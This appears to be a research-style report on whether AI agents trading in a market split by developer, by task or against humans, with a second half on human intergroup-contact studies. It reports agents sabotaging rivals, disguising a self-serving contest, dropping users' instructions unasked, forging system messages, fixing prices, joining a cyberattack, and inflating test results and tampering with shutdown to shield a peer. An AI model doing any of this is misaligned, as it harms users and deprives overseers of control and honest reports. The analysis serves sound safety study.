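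That 98% understates Mythos 5's use of force. In some of those episodes, one agent first won by force, then undid what it had done and made peace. Anthropic warns that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner. In a real market, even an hour-long lockout could make a principal lose its delivery.

A truce can also be bad for the agents' users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, reasoned privately that it would probably win and should avoid looking as if it had chosen the test for that reason. It did win, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions without anyone asking those users. Other truces went better, with the agents cleaning up the damage, explaining the clash and asking for a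 human to step in.

The experiment is strong evidence that agents can become hostile without forming groups. All three agents were copies of one model, so hiding family names or raising the mixing rate would have changed nothing. The experiment is weaker evidence for limiting contact, because the agents that made peace did so by finding out what the others had been told to do, which took more communication. The researchers varied the model but not the tasks or what the agents knew at the start, so we can't tell how much of the fighting came from the conflict between the tasks and how much from the agents not knowing about it. A one-line notice that two other agents had jobs on the same server might have prevented much of the fighting.

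### Whether threats make agents take sides

Fights between individual agents are harmful, but a hostile bloc forms only when agents take sides. Two studies have tested whether a threat from another group makes agents take sides, and their results conflict.

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, put 25 agents into a simulated town for three days and divided them into two arbitrary groups. Throughout, they inserted statements into each agent's perceptions and memories. These statements described some agents as feeling physically threatened by the other group or fearing for their resources ("realistic" threat), and others as feeling that their values and traditions were under threat ("symbolic" threat). Some agents had both feelings and some had neither.

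Both kinds of threat led to more hostile acts, but realistic threat had about twice the effect (a coefficient of 0.33 against 0.16). Where agents already felt a realistic threat, adding a symbolic one made almost no difference. Symbolic threat led to hostile acts almost entirely by making agents favour their own group, while realistic threat also had a direct effect. Threatened agents used more hateful language too, but this didn't predict hostile acts in the following hour, so an operator who monitored only what agents wrote would have had little warning.

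The results on contact are mixed. Agents that had friendly contact with the other group committed fewer hostile acts in the next hour. Nobody had assigned that contact, however, so the friendlier agents may have sought more of it. In further simulations, the researchers separated the groups and made one four times as large as the other. Separation greatly reduced the total number of hostile acts, as supporters of limited contact would hope. But it reduced hostility among the minority and increased it among the majority, so separation might not make a small developer much safer in a market that Alder dominated.

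*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* reports, by contrast, that hostility from the other group had no general effect on favouritism across the fifteen OpenAI models. After ten ordinary rounds of a point-sharing game, Chen gave agents a script in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agents' group for five rounds. Favouritism rose by 2.4 points on gpt-4o and fell by 2.0 on gpt-5.1. gpt-6-astra reported identifying much more strongly with its group but still divided points equally between strangers from the two groups.

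When Chen added a neutral third group and let agents give up three of their ten points to change groups, many chose to leave after the attacks, including all those on gpt-4.1, gpt-4o and gpt-6-astra. On every model, at least 82% of the agents that left joined the neutral group. Mistreatment by an agent's own group had a more consistent effect. When two members of the group singled an agent out and the rest went along with it, on 12 of the 15 models the agent gave far less even to members who had played no part.

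The two studies differ in ways that probably explain the conflict. Abdurahman and colleagues repeatedly told each agent how it felt, and chose Mistral models because more popular ones suppress hostility. Chen showed agents a record of attacks and let them decide how to react, which is closer to what would happen in a market. But Chen's agents could retaliate only by withholding points, so the study might have missed hostility that would have appeared if they had had other ways to retaliate. Anthropic's experiment suggests that this limit matters. Claude is one of the models that Abdurahman and colleagues avoided as too restrained, yet Claude agents sabotaged each other when doing so helped them finish a task.

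The evidence so far suggests that incompatible tasks can make today's commercial models fight, and that an attack by another group doesn't reliably make them unite. None of these experiments tested incompatible tasks on agents from rival developers, which is the most important case for understanding hostile blocs.

### Peaceful agents that fix prices

The second argument for limiting contact concerns agents that cooperate too well. In the Bertrand game, which economists use to study price competition, several sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest, so sellers can undercut each other until hardly any profit remains. Anthropic's pricing game was of this kind, with every agent paying a wholesale price of 10. In the first round, one agent with a private channel argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and price floors soon followed.

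In the paper market, if all the sellers held out for 115, the buyer's gain on a pallet would fall from 20 to 5 and the seller's would rise from 20 to 35. The combined gain would still be 40, and no agent would refuse another because of its family. An auditor looking only for hostility would miss the shift of 15 per pallet from buyers to sellers.

However, limiting contact didn't solve this problem in Anthropic's test, because agents with no direct channel still matched prices through the public listings. Agents built on the same model may hardly need to communicate, because they tend to come up with the same ideas. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their first piece of work the same name. Sellers built on models from different developers might therefore find it harder to settle on a price without communicating, which is a reason to mix model families among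 sellers.

The public listings also create a problem for supporters of visible conduct. If an operator lets everyone see completed deals so that Alder and Birch agents can learn to treat each other fairly, sellers also get the information they need to match prices. The operator could publish whether each agent delivered on time and keep prices private, but then buyers would find it harder to notice that they were overpaying.

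Developers face a similar trade-off when they train agents. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that training agents to work as subordinates in a team makes them more willing to abandon their own task for the group's, and so to collude. Competitive training encourages conflict and exploitation. Rewarding each agent for its share of the team's success gives agents a reason to exaggerate what they did and hide their work from the others.

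Anderson's example of a simulated business competition suggests that more of one problem doesn't always mean less of the other, so a developer may not be able to simply look for a balance between them. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in that competition. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

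Real incidents have so far involved unwanted cooperation more than feuds between groups. During a 2026 cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI agents coordinated through channels nobody had intended them to use, and some cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson recommends always using a different model to monitor a group of agents, ideally one from a different family, because copies of one model may all go wrong together. Operators who follow this advice will want a Birch monitor to be fair to the Alder agents it watches, but not so friendly that it overlooks what they do.

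### When getting on well helps the stronger side

Psychologists have a related worry that, among people, members of a weaker group who get on well with a stronger one may stop pressing claims they ought to press. *The Irony of Harmony* (Saguy, Tausch and colleagues, 2009) reports two studies that tested this. In the first, according to the Association for Psychological Science's account, one group of students had the power to hand out course credits to both groups. Beforehand, the groups talked about either what they had in common or their differences. Students in the weaker group expected a fairer division if they had talked about common ground, but the stronger group favoured itself after either conversation.

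The second study surveyed Israeli Arabs. Those with more Jewish friends saw Jews as fairer to Arabs, and people who saw Jews that way were less supportive of social change. A survey can't establish that the friendships caused this. Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact*, combined 98 studies of more than 213,000 members of disadvantaged groups and found only a slight tendency in the same direction, with a correlation of −0.07 between contact and perceiving injustice. Roughly a quarter to a third of the studies pointed the other way. Once they allowed for bad experiences with the stronger group, good experiences made no difference. People with many pleasant encounters also tend to have had fewer unpleasant ones, and the unpleasant ones may be what spurs them to act.

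The effect of friendly contact also depends on what the stronger side says. Shum and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which friendly contact did not weaken people's readiness to act, and sometimes strengthened it, when the partner from the stronger group openly condemned the inequality. So the human evidence only weakly supports the idea that friendliness itself is the danger.

Agents might still be prone to something similar, since they tend to believe what others tell them. Anthropic gave an agent four sources of information about which route to choose, one of which lied at a fixed rate, and never told the agent that a source might be unreliable. When that rate was higher, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A corner shop's agent might have bought paper from the same large supplier for a year without a problem. If it then accepted the supplier's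 claim that 115 was the going rate and stopped asking for other quotes, the shop would overpay because of the good relationship. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents become less demanding as a relationship goes on.

### What separation would cost

The simplest objection to keeping agents apart is that their principals would lose money. Suppose 50 of every 100 possible paper sales are between an Alder agent and a Birch agent, and each sale produces a combined gain of 40. Banning those 50 sales gives up a total gain of 2,000, unless the agents can find equally good partners within their own families.

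Agents can also get more done by working together, though the headline figures may overstate the gain. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part of the software alone. The group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its flaws were in parts of the software that the separate agents hadn't been told to search. Within the same parts, the two methods found flaws at a similar rate for the work done. The clearer benefit was variety, because only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. All these agents had the same goal, so the comparison doesn't show whether contact between rivals is worth the risk.

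A second objection is that nobody can settle every goal beforehand. With 100 principals, 4,950 pairs might have clashing instructions, and each new instruction could create another clash. Most instructions are also incomplete. Anthropic gives the example of telling an agent to buy shoes, which implies a size and a budget that the user may not mention. Some goals are also better left unstated. A buyer might have to register that a pallet is worth 120 to it so that the operator can check for conflicts, and it would lose much of its bargaining power if the seller found out.

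Settling goals first therefore works best where agents share something that only one of them can control, such as a server or the last pallet in a warehouse. The operator can decide in advance who controls it without knowing everything the principals want. Buyers and sellers, however, will always disagree about price, and a market exists partly to settle that. The operator would need some way to arbitrate clashes that emerge only later.

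The third objection is that isolation may create the groups it is supposed to keep from fighting. In Whitaker and colleagues' simulations, agents that dealt mostly with their own group became more prejudiced, and in Kaduna the men in single-religion classes discriminated more than men who had taken no class. Robbers Cave provides similar evidence. The Rattlers and the Eagles had become groups before they met, and one tournament was enough to set them against each other. The boys in the 1953 camp, who had started out as friends, were much harder to divide.

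## Whether agents divide by developer, by task or against humans

Mixing Alder and Birch agents makes sense only if agents take sides by developer. If they mostly fight over tasks, two Alder agents with conflicting instructions need help as much as an Alder agent and a Birch agent do, and mixing the families won't help. If they side with other AI systems against people, teaching the families to trust one another could do harm. There is some evidence on all three possibilities, most of it from 2026.

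### How models treat their own family

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, by researchers at Anthropic and its Fellows Program, is the most direct test of whether agents divide by developer. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in seven settings where one agent could help or protect another, though doing so often set back its own work. They call this behavior "welfare regard", but they measured only what agents did, so they can't tell whether concern for the other agent caused it.

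Each agent was told its partner's model name, which appeared in the instructions, in a file listing both agents or at the top of every turn, depending on the setting. Averaged across settings, Opus showed regard in 48% of cases when the other agent was a Claude model and 36% when it came from another developer. Gemini also showed more regard for its own family, while Grok showed less, and GPT-5.5 and Kimi showed no clear difference.

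In a setting fairly close to the paper market, two agents buy supplies for the same department. The first has $12,382 and a list of six items costing $12,245, while the second has no money and a list of eight items costing $1,987. If the first agent transfers $1,987, the second can buy all eight items, but the first has to give up buying at least one of its own. Opus made the transfer in 45% of sessions with another Opus and 21% of sessions with other models.

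The table compares how agents treated copies of themselves with how they treated the other four models, in percentages:

| What the agent could do | All five models: copies | All five models: others | Opus: copies | Opus: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up some of its six computing jobs (share given up) | 16.3 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 17.7 |
| Give away software-testing capacity | 83.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 26.3 |
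| Transfer purchasing money | 13.5 | 11.5 | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Comfort a worker whom a reviewer had insulted | 37.0 | 32.0 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Step in when another agent abused a worker | 63.3 | 60.8 | 85.0 | 63.3 |
| Encourage a struggling peer | 18.0 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Offer a struggling peer practical help | 20.0 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Across all five models, most of the differences are small, and one is in the opposite direction. Only the difference in offers of practical help was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after correcting for the seven tests. When the researchers repeated the test with the abused worker, using twice as many episodes per label, Opus's 22-point gap shrank to less than 3 points.

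Gemini's preference for Gemini workers is hard to interpret. As a manager, it comforted them in 85% of episodes and other workers in 35% on average. But it comforted GPT-5.5 workers almost as often (80%), and Opus comforted Gemini workers even more often (90%), so the way Gemini workers expressed distress may have led most managers to comfort them. Grok's coldness towards Grok agents is also hard to interpret, because in the computing setting they asked for help in only 23% of runs, while the other models asked in at least 86%.

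The researchers also tested whether Opus was responding to its partner's name or its behaviour. They ran 320 further sessions of the purchasing task in which the partner was either Opus or GPT-5.5 and could appear under either name. Opus sent money to 55% of partners labelled Opus and 21% of those labelled GPT-5.5. The partner's actual model made almost no difference (37% and 39%), although the two models behaved differently. Opus was responding to the name, so hiding names should remove most of this bias.

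An auditor who relied on the agents' explanations would probably miss this favoritism. Opus usually justified giving money to a partner labelled Claude as efficient, and justified withholding it from other partners as focusing on its task. When the researchers repeated the Opus pairing and collected summaries of its reasoning, Opus mentioned the partner's identity in half of the sessions. In some, it reasoned that both desks were run by "copies of me" and so weren't really competing.

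There is little evidence that all of Anthropic's agents would form a bloc. That would require Opus to favour other Anthropic models as well as copies of itself, but in six of the seven settings the partner from its own family was another Opus 4.8. In the seventh, Opus designed experiments on other models and showed only modestly more regard for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for other developers' models.

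The purchasing test also had no unlabelled sessions, so it can't separate favouritism towards Opus from hostility towards GPT-5.5. Favouritism seems more likely, since an agent that spends its budget on its own list is only doing its assigned task. None of the seven settings tested whether an agent would accept a loss to avoid another family, as an Alder agent does when it refuses a fair Birch offer.

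### Software kits and grades

Developers also shape their agents' apparent loyalties through the products they build around a model. *The Quiet Bundling* describes a 2026 test in which two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had to add an AI feature to a program using either Anthropic's software kit or OpenAI's. When free to choose, Claude Code picked Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and Codex picked OpenAI's almost always. When the instructions used invented performance figures to describe the rival's kit as better, Codex mostly switched but Claude Code didn't.

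The researchers then gave the same tasks to Opus 4.6, the model inside Claude Code, without the surrounding product. It chose Anthropic's kit only 22% of the time. Claude Code includes a description of a built-in skill for using Anthropic's kit, and in at least one case the model cited that description as its reason. When the agents had to appoint a model as judge and the instructions recommended a competitor, Opus appointed itself 92% of the time inside Claude Code and 7% outside it.

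This looks more like familiarity than loyalty. An agent that has instructions for one kit has a practical reason to use it. A loyal model should have kept its preference when the researchers took the product away. Choosing a tool also differs from deciding how to treat another agent. Still, whether the cause is familiarity or loyalty, a paper buyer would lose money if its agent came with a ready-made connection to Alder suppliers and never looked at Birch's.

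Evidence on grading is mixed. The two coding agents in that test showed no meaningful bias towards code labelled as their own company's. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents grade written answers that all came from one model but carried different models' names. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Every agent also gave higher marks to answers labelled with the names of more capable models, so a name can affect a grade by suggesting quality. Asking for fair ratings removed Claude Code's bias but not Codex's.

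Betley and colleagues found clearer differences when users asked about AI companies. Claude models rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst if the user was considering investing in Anthropic instead of OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, so they warn against using these results to rank developers.

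Older studies of models as judges found that they favour their own writing. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that this may partly reflect real differences in quality, though models have also shown bias towards their own judgements and those of their family. A study cited in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* controlled for quality using experts' ratings and still found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own families. That is a reason to be careful about letting an Alder agent judge a dispute between an Alder seller and a Birch buyer, even if Alder agents trade fairly.

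### Cooperation between copies

By default, agents don't cooperate even with copies of themselves when they can gain by not cooperating, which suggests they aren't loyal to their own kind. *CoopEval* (2026) tested every pairing of its models, including copies of the same model, in games with this incentive, and all the modern models failed to cooperate throughout.

Telling agents that they are alike can change this. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, which is like a donation game in which both players decide at once. They told each of nine models how similar its partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models never cooperated at 0% but always did once the score reached 80%. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, then stopped altogether as the score rose further.

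The models' written reasoning suggests that many cooperated out of self-interest. Suppose an agent loses 7 by giving and gains 10 when its partner gives. It expects its partner to copy its choice with probability s, and otherwise to refuse. Giving then earns it 10s − 7 on average and refusing earns 0, so giving is better when s is above 0.7. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's. But an agent that reasons this way doesn't need to care about its own model family, and would cooperate just as readily with an agent from another family that reasons as it does.

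Models seem quick to see models from other developers as similar to themselves. When Kundu and colleagues showed five models from four developers one another's answers and reasoning, the models generally rated each other as highly similar. The researchers also cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected to reason alike, not on whether they shared a model. However, some models still cooperated when their similarity score came from random coin tosses. An operator who faked the scores or measured similarity badly could therefore divide agents into groups that don't reflect any real difference.

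Having a copy as a partner doesn't always help either. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that knowing they faced a copy helped models in games that reward making the same choice. That knowledge could hurt them in games that required different choices, because both tended to pick the same option. For example, two Alder sellers might send their lorries to the same district even though each would earn more if they served different ones.

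Agents could also divide by developer even if they paid no attention to who developed the others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that when 25 models from seven developers played one another, the developer was the main predictor of how often a model cooperated. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56.8% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. If agents with such different habits judged each other purely on past conduct, the cooperative ones would soon deal mostly among themselves. Their trade figures would look like those of a hostile bloc, even though each refusal to deal was a fair response to past conduct.

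An auditor could tell the difference by putting a Birch label on an agent with an excellent record and checking whether Alder agents still accepted its offers. The distinction would matter most after a developer released a new model. Cooperation fell 33-fold across generations of OpenAI's models and rose sevenfold across Google's, so an agent that judged new models by their developer would often be relying on an outdated reputation.

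### Agents with clashing tasks

The sharpest conflict on record was among three copies of one Claude model, and its only source was their incompatible instructions. The computing setting in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* provides similar evidence from more models. Two agents shared two processors for a fixed period. One had already booked all the time, so the other could finish nothing unless the first gave up time.

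All five models cheated more often when they were waiting. Gemini cheated by far the most, trying to in 61% of runs when it was waiting and 18% when it held the booking. Agents altered their own jobs or tried to interfere with their partner's, and some waiting Gemini agents forged system messages telling the other agent to cancel its work. Pairing two copies of the same model did not obviously reduce tampering. The researchers discarded 13 of the 100 runs between copies because tampering had affected the result, compared with 33 of the 400 runs between different models.

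An agent's assigned role could also outweigh its partner's identity. In the software-testing setting, Opus nearly always gave capacity away when its instructions made it responsible for all the agents' outcomes, but almost never when it was instructed to clear its own service's backlog. The gap between how it treated Opus and GPT-5.5 partners was widest when the instructions hardly described its role, so a principal could reduce the bias by describing the agent's role more clearly.

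But conflicting tasks don't necessarily produce groups. The three Claude agents each fought alone, as did the agents in the queue. For a bloc to form, many agents would need a common interest against many others, as paper sellers have in keeping prices high. A sellers' bloc would include both Alder and Birch agents, and friendlier relations between the two families might help it hold together.

### Agents and humans

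The third possible division, between AI agents and people, has had one fairly direct test. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang and colleagues divided 64 agents into two groups and had them share out points, much as Tajfel's schoolboys did. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to split points between two recipients, and giving more to one always meant giving less to the other. The task had three versions, which differed in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained. In all three, agents favoured their own group over the other group of agents.

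When the researchers told agents that the other group was entirely human, the bias disappeared in all three versions, and the agents chose splits close to the middle. Wang and colleagues think that models pick up group bias from human writing, along with a separate norm of treating people fairly that limits this bias. The norm seems fragile, because the bias could return when agents doubted that the others were human.

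That is a problem for a market in which people act through agents. The owner of a corner shop may deal with Alder sellers only through a Birch agent. If Alder agents are fair to humans only when they believe they are dealing with one, the owner may not benefit from that fairness. The experiment didn't test this, because its agents faced either other agents or supposed humans, never an agent acting for a human.

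Agents that share points fairly won't necessarily side with people against other AI systems. In a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues, described in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, all eight leading models tested acted to protect another model from being shut down, against their operators' intentions. Their methods included inflating its test results and tampering with the shutdown mechanism. About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the evaluation group METR found that they did so from "a general inclination to help their peers". Since these agents all came from one developer, nobody can tell whether they would have helped a Claude or Gemini agent too.

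If agents already help their peers evade control, encouraging Alder and Birch agents to see each other as peers could lead them to help each other evade it across families. Whoever runs a contact programme should therefore check both whether agents trade more and whether they still report one another's misconduct.

### What would show a division by developer

The evidence that agents divide by developer is weak. In at least some tasks, Opus 4.8 shares more with partners labelled as copies of itself, but most of the other models tested show no consistent preference of this kind. None of these studies found an agent paying to harm or avoid another developer's agents. There is better evidence that conflicting tasks cause hostility, so the operator of the paper market should check for those first.

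An experiment that made loyalty to a developer conflict with a shared task could change that judgement. It would put Alder and Birch agents on the same team, with a shared goal, against another mixed team. If Alder agents leaked information to Alder opponents or withheld it from Birch teammates, their loyalty to the family would be stronger than their commitment to the task. The experiment should include several models from each developer, to distinguish loyalty to a family from loyalty to copies of the same model, and some agents with no label. It should also let agents refuse deals that would benefit both sides. If agents from several developers refused such deals only when they saw a rival family's name, contact between agents from different developers would address a real division.

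## How much contact, what kind, and whether its effect reaches strangers

An operator who knew that Alder and Birch agents divide by developer would still get conflicting advice on how much to mix them. In the simulations by Whitaker and colleagues, prejudice stayed low only when more than about 80% of interactions were with outsiders. Experiments on people have reported benefits from programmes that took a few hours a week and left participants free to spend the rest with their own group. Both findings can be right, because mixing works differently in the simulation than contact researchers think it does in people.

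### A share of dealings and a number of hours

The simulated agents treat outsiders well only while they depend on them for most of their help, not because meeting outsiders makes the agents like them. A few extra interactions therefore make little difference, and prejudice would return once the agents depended on outsiders less.

People can change their minds about a group they don't depend on. A rich pupil in Delhi who enjoys working with a poor classmate may become kinder to poor children without ever needing their help. Whitaker and colleagues similarly note that research on contact explains such changes through sophisticated thinking, which their agents lack. The two figures also can't be converted into each other, because their 80% is a permanent share of an agent's dealings, while four hours a week is more like a temporary treatment.

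Longer contact mostly hasn't had larger effects. The experiments in Lowe's review ranged from a few minutes on a doorstep to more than a thousand hours in an army camp, with a median of one hour, and duration did not predict the size of the effect. In Hungary, researchers randomised seating charts in state schools, which gave pupils several hundred hours beside a classmate from another ethnic group. With over two thousand pupils, they detected no change in discrimination or friendships. A training programme in Afghanistan brought locals and migrants together for more than 300 hours and didn't change how the locals behaved towards migrants. Long programmes differ from short ones in many other ways, so these comparisons are rough, but they give an operator little reason to expect that doubling the hours would double the benefit.

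Extra contact can backfire. At two-week youth camps in West Bengal, researchers put boys in teams of ten with either two or five Muslims. Boys with more teammates of the other religion were less willing afterwards to play with a stranger of that religion, by 0.22 standard deviations, mainly because of the Hindu boys. Yet attending the camps improved relations overall compared with not attending, and the new friendships lasted at least a year. In Lebanon, twelve weeks of mixed classes led Lebanese and Syrian teenagers to give less prejudiced answers but made them 5 percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The researchers suggest that some of the teenagers had already had as much contact as they wanted.

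The relative sizes of the groups may matter too. Lowe cites a resettlement programme in Indonesia, where communities with many small ethnic groups integrated better than those with a few large ones. Lowe also cites a study of German classrooms, where native pupils favoured their own group most when about half their classmates were immigrants. The paper market has two equal halves, which is close to the mix that had the worst results in Indonesia, Germany and West Bengal.

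Frequent contact with outsiders hasn't by itself made language-model agents fairer. Half of each agent's interactions were with outsiders in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, and slightly more than half were in Lee's simulations, yet favouritism grew over the rounds with most models. Much of the treatment these agents saw was unequal, and more rounds gave them more of it to copy.

### When more mixing makes things worse

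An illustration with invented numbers shows why the same increase in mixing can help in one market and do harm in another. Suppose an Alder agent can help a partner at a cost of 7, and its help is worth 10 to the partner. A share m of its dealings are with Birch agents, and a share q of those Birch agents return help. Birch agents give nothing to an agent that refuses them, so refusing every Birch agent earns 0. Helping every Birch agent earns, on average over all the Alder agent's dealings,

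m(10q − 7).

Helping everyone therefore beats refusing everyone only if q is above 0.7. If the market keeps individual records of who returns help, the Alder agent can help only those agents. It then gains 3 each time and loses nothing on the rest, so it earns 3mq.

| Share of Birch agents that return help (q) | Mixing rate (m) | Gain from helping every Birch agent | Gain from helping only those that return it |
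|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.44 |

Raising the mixing rate from 0.1 to 0.8 multiplies every gain or loss by eight. More mixing therefore makes helping Birch agents much more attractive to an Alder agent if nine in ten of them return help, but gives it a stronger reason to refuse them all if only six in ten do. Records let the agent choose its partners, so with the same six in ten it gains 1.44 instead of losing 0.8 by helping everyone.

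The records don't have to be perfect. Suppose they are wrong about one Birch agent in ten, so that the Alder agent turns away some good partners and helps some bad ones. At q = 0.6 and m = 0.8, its gain falls from 1.44 to about 1.07, and it stays positive until the records are wrong about nearly four agents in ten.

The assumption that Birch agents stop helping those who refuse them matters more. If Birch agents could see only the Alder family's reputation, as in Masuda's model, they might go on helping an Alder agent that never helped them, and that agent would gain 10mq and lose nothing. An agent that helped everyone would then end up 7m worse off than one that refused, or 5.6 at a mixing rate of 0.8, however many Birch agents returned help. Before raising the mixing rate, an operator should therefore find out how often agents return help and whether they can identify those who don't.

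### Teammates and opponents

The best evidence that the kind of contact matters comes from Lowe's experiment with cricket leagues in India. Lowe randomly assigned men to single-caste teams, mixed-caste teams or a control group that didn't play, and also randomised which teams played each other. One man could therefore meet players from other castes as teammates, while another met them as opponents.

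Having teammates from other castes had strong positive effects on behaviour. When the men later chose players for a future match, those whose teammates had all been from other castes picked about 50% more other-caste players. Playing against other castes seemed to have negative effects, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. This harm is also less certain than the benefit from teammates because Lowe hadn't said in advance that the experiment would test the effects of opponents.

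Lowe also varied how players were paid. Some were paid for their own performance, which gave teammates a reason to compete, and others for their team's performance. Mixed teams had similar benefits under both schemes. This is encouraging for an operator who wants Alder and Birch agents to do joint jobs but has to pay their principals separately. It is also evidence against explaining the benefit purely by financial dependence, since team pay should then have produced a larger benefit.

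Competition doesn't always make opponents hostile. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa reports an experiment with amateur football teams of Christians who had fled the Islamic State. Mousa randomly assigned each team either three Muslim players or three more Christian players for a two-month league. Matches between all-Christian and mixed teams produced no more yellow and red cards than other matches, and Christians on all-Christian teams did not become more prejudiced over the season. Competing against Muslims seems to have had no effect on them, good or bad.

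In the paper market, the mixing rate counts a joint delivery and a bidding war for the last pallet as one cross-family dealing each. The cricket results suggest that the operator should count cooperative and competitive dealings separately. An ordinary sale has elements of both, because buyer and seller both want the deal but disagree about the price.

### Bad encounters and silent ones

Some researchers who study contact between groups think a bad encounter with another group affects attitudes more than a good one. If that were true of agents, one delivery of damp paper might undo the goodwill from several good ones, and a market where most deals went well could still become more hostile as the groups traded more.

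The psychologist Fiona Barlow and colleagues analysed a survey that followed 17,398 New Zealanders from 2011 to 2014. Participants reported how often they had good and bad contact with other ethnic groups, and how warm or angry they felt towards those groups. *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact* (Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026), which Barlow co-wrote, checked whether such surveys can show that contact changes attitudes. It re-analysed 31 datasets, including the New Zealand one, with 33,348 people in total.

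Researchers usually compare people who had the same attitudes at one survey, to see whether those with more contact have different attitudes at the next. In this comparison, good contact was followed by better attitudes and bad contact by worse ones. But a lasting trait could produce the same pattern. Someone with strongly authoritarian views, for example, may have little contact with outsiders and dislike them year after year, without either causing the other. Friehs and colleagues tried two stricter methods. In one, they also accounted for people's contact and attitudes at earlier surveys. In the other, they compared each person's contact and attitudes with that person's own usual levels. They didn't find that good or bad contact changed later attitudes with either method.

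This weakens the evidence that bad encounters do lasting damage, and it equally weakens the survey evidence for the benefits of good ones. Short-lived effects remain possible, because the surveys were often many months apart and could have missed them. The problem doesn't affect the randomised experiments, because assigning contact at random prevents people's lasting traits from influencing how much contact they have.

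One of those experiments tested what happens when people see members of another group but don't interact with them. In *Attitudes Towards Immigrants Among Boston-area Commuters*, Green describes how the political scientist Ryan Enos worked at nine railway stations in mostly white suburbs, where on average 4.4% of residents were Hispanic. At each station, Enos picked two rush-hour trains close together in time and chose one at random. For ten working days, a pair of native Spanish speakers waited on the platform for that train. They didn't know the purpose of the experiment and had no instructions to talk to anyone.

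Commuters answered questions about immigration before the experiment. Enos surveyed a random half of them again after three days and the other half after ten. Those who had shared a platform with the Spanish speakers had become more likely to want less immigration and less willing to let illegal immigrants without criminal records stay. Their support for making English the national language, which most of them already favored, also rose slightly. The effects were stronger among people who waited on the platform instead of in their cars. After ten days the effects were in the same direction but weaker than after three, which Enos takes as a sign that people were getting used to the newcomers.

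Ten days is too short to know whether the reaction would have disappeared. But the experiment gives a reason not to count mere presence as contact. An operator could fill Alder agents' search results with Birch sellers without ever arranging a sale between the two groups. Nobody seems to have tested how agents would react to that.

### Muslim teammates and Muslim strangers

Contact would be most valuable to an operator if it improved how an Alder agent treats Birch agents it has never met, because in a market of thousands, most Birch agents will be strangers. Mousa designed an experiment to test whether contact has this wider effect among people, and measured how Christians treated both the Muslims they knew from the league and other Muslims.

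Within the league, the gains were large. Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely than those on all-Christian teams to say they wouldn't mind joining a mixed team next season. They were 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims at least once a week. Some of this contact was new, because 15% of the mixed teams had recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood.

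Mousa found no detectable change in players' behaviour outside the league. Every player received an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car. Those with Muslim teammates were not detectably more likely than the others to use it, to attend a mixed dinner with their families, or to give their $1 survey payment to a neutral charity instead of a Christian organisation. They were also no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours, and they blamed Muslim civilians for Christians' suffering as much as the others did. But they agreed more strongly that Iraq's religious and ethnic divisions were arbitrary.

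Part of the gap may come from the tests, since voting for a Muslim player takes little effort, while eating in Mosul takes time, fuel and some courage. Mousa also points to the war, which left many Christians believing that their Muslim neighbours had helped the Islamic State.

Another possible explanation is dependence, which would fit the evolutionary models. Christians needed their Muslim teammates in order to win but needed nothing from a restaurant owner in Mosul. Dependence can't be the full explanation, though, because the prize votes went to players on other teams, who had done nothing to help the voters win.

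Two results hinted that the effect of contact can extend to strangers. Players on mixed teams that got to the final became more tolerant towards Muslim strangers, while success on an all-Christian team made little difference. Players on mixed teams also treated strangers better than players in a separate league with no Muslims. But Mousa hadn't planned these comparisons, and assignment to the separate league wasn't random.

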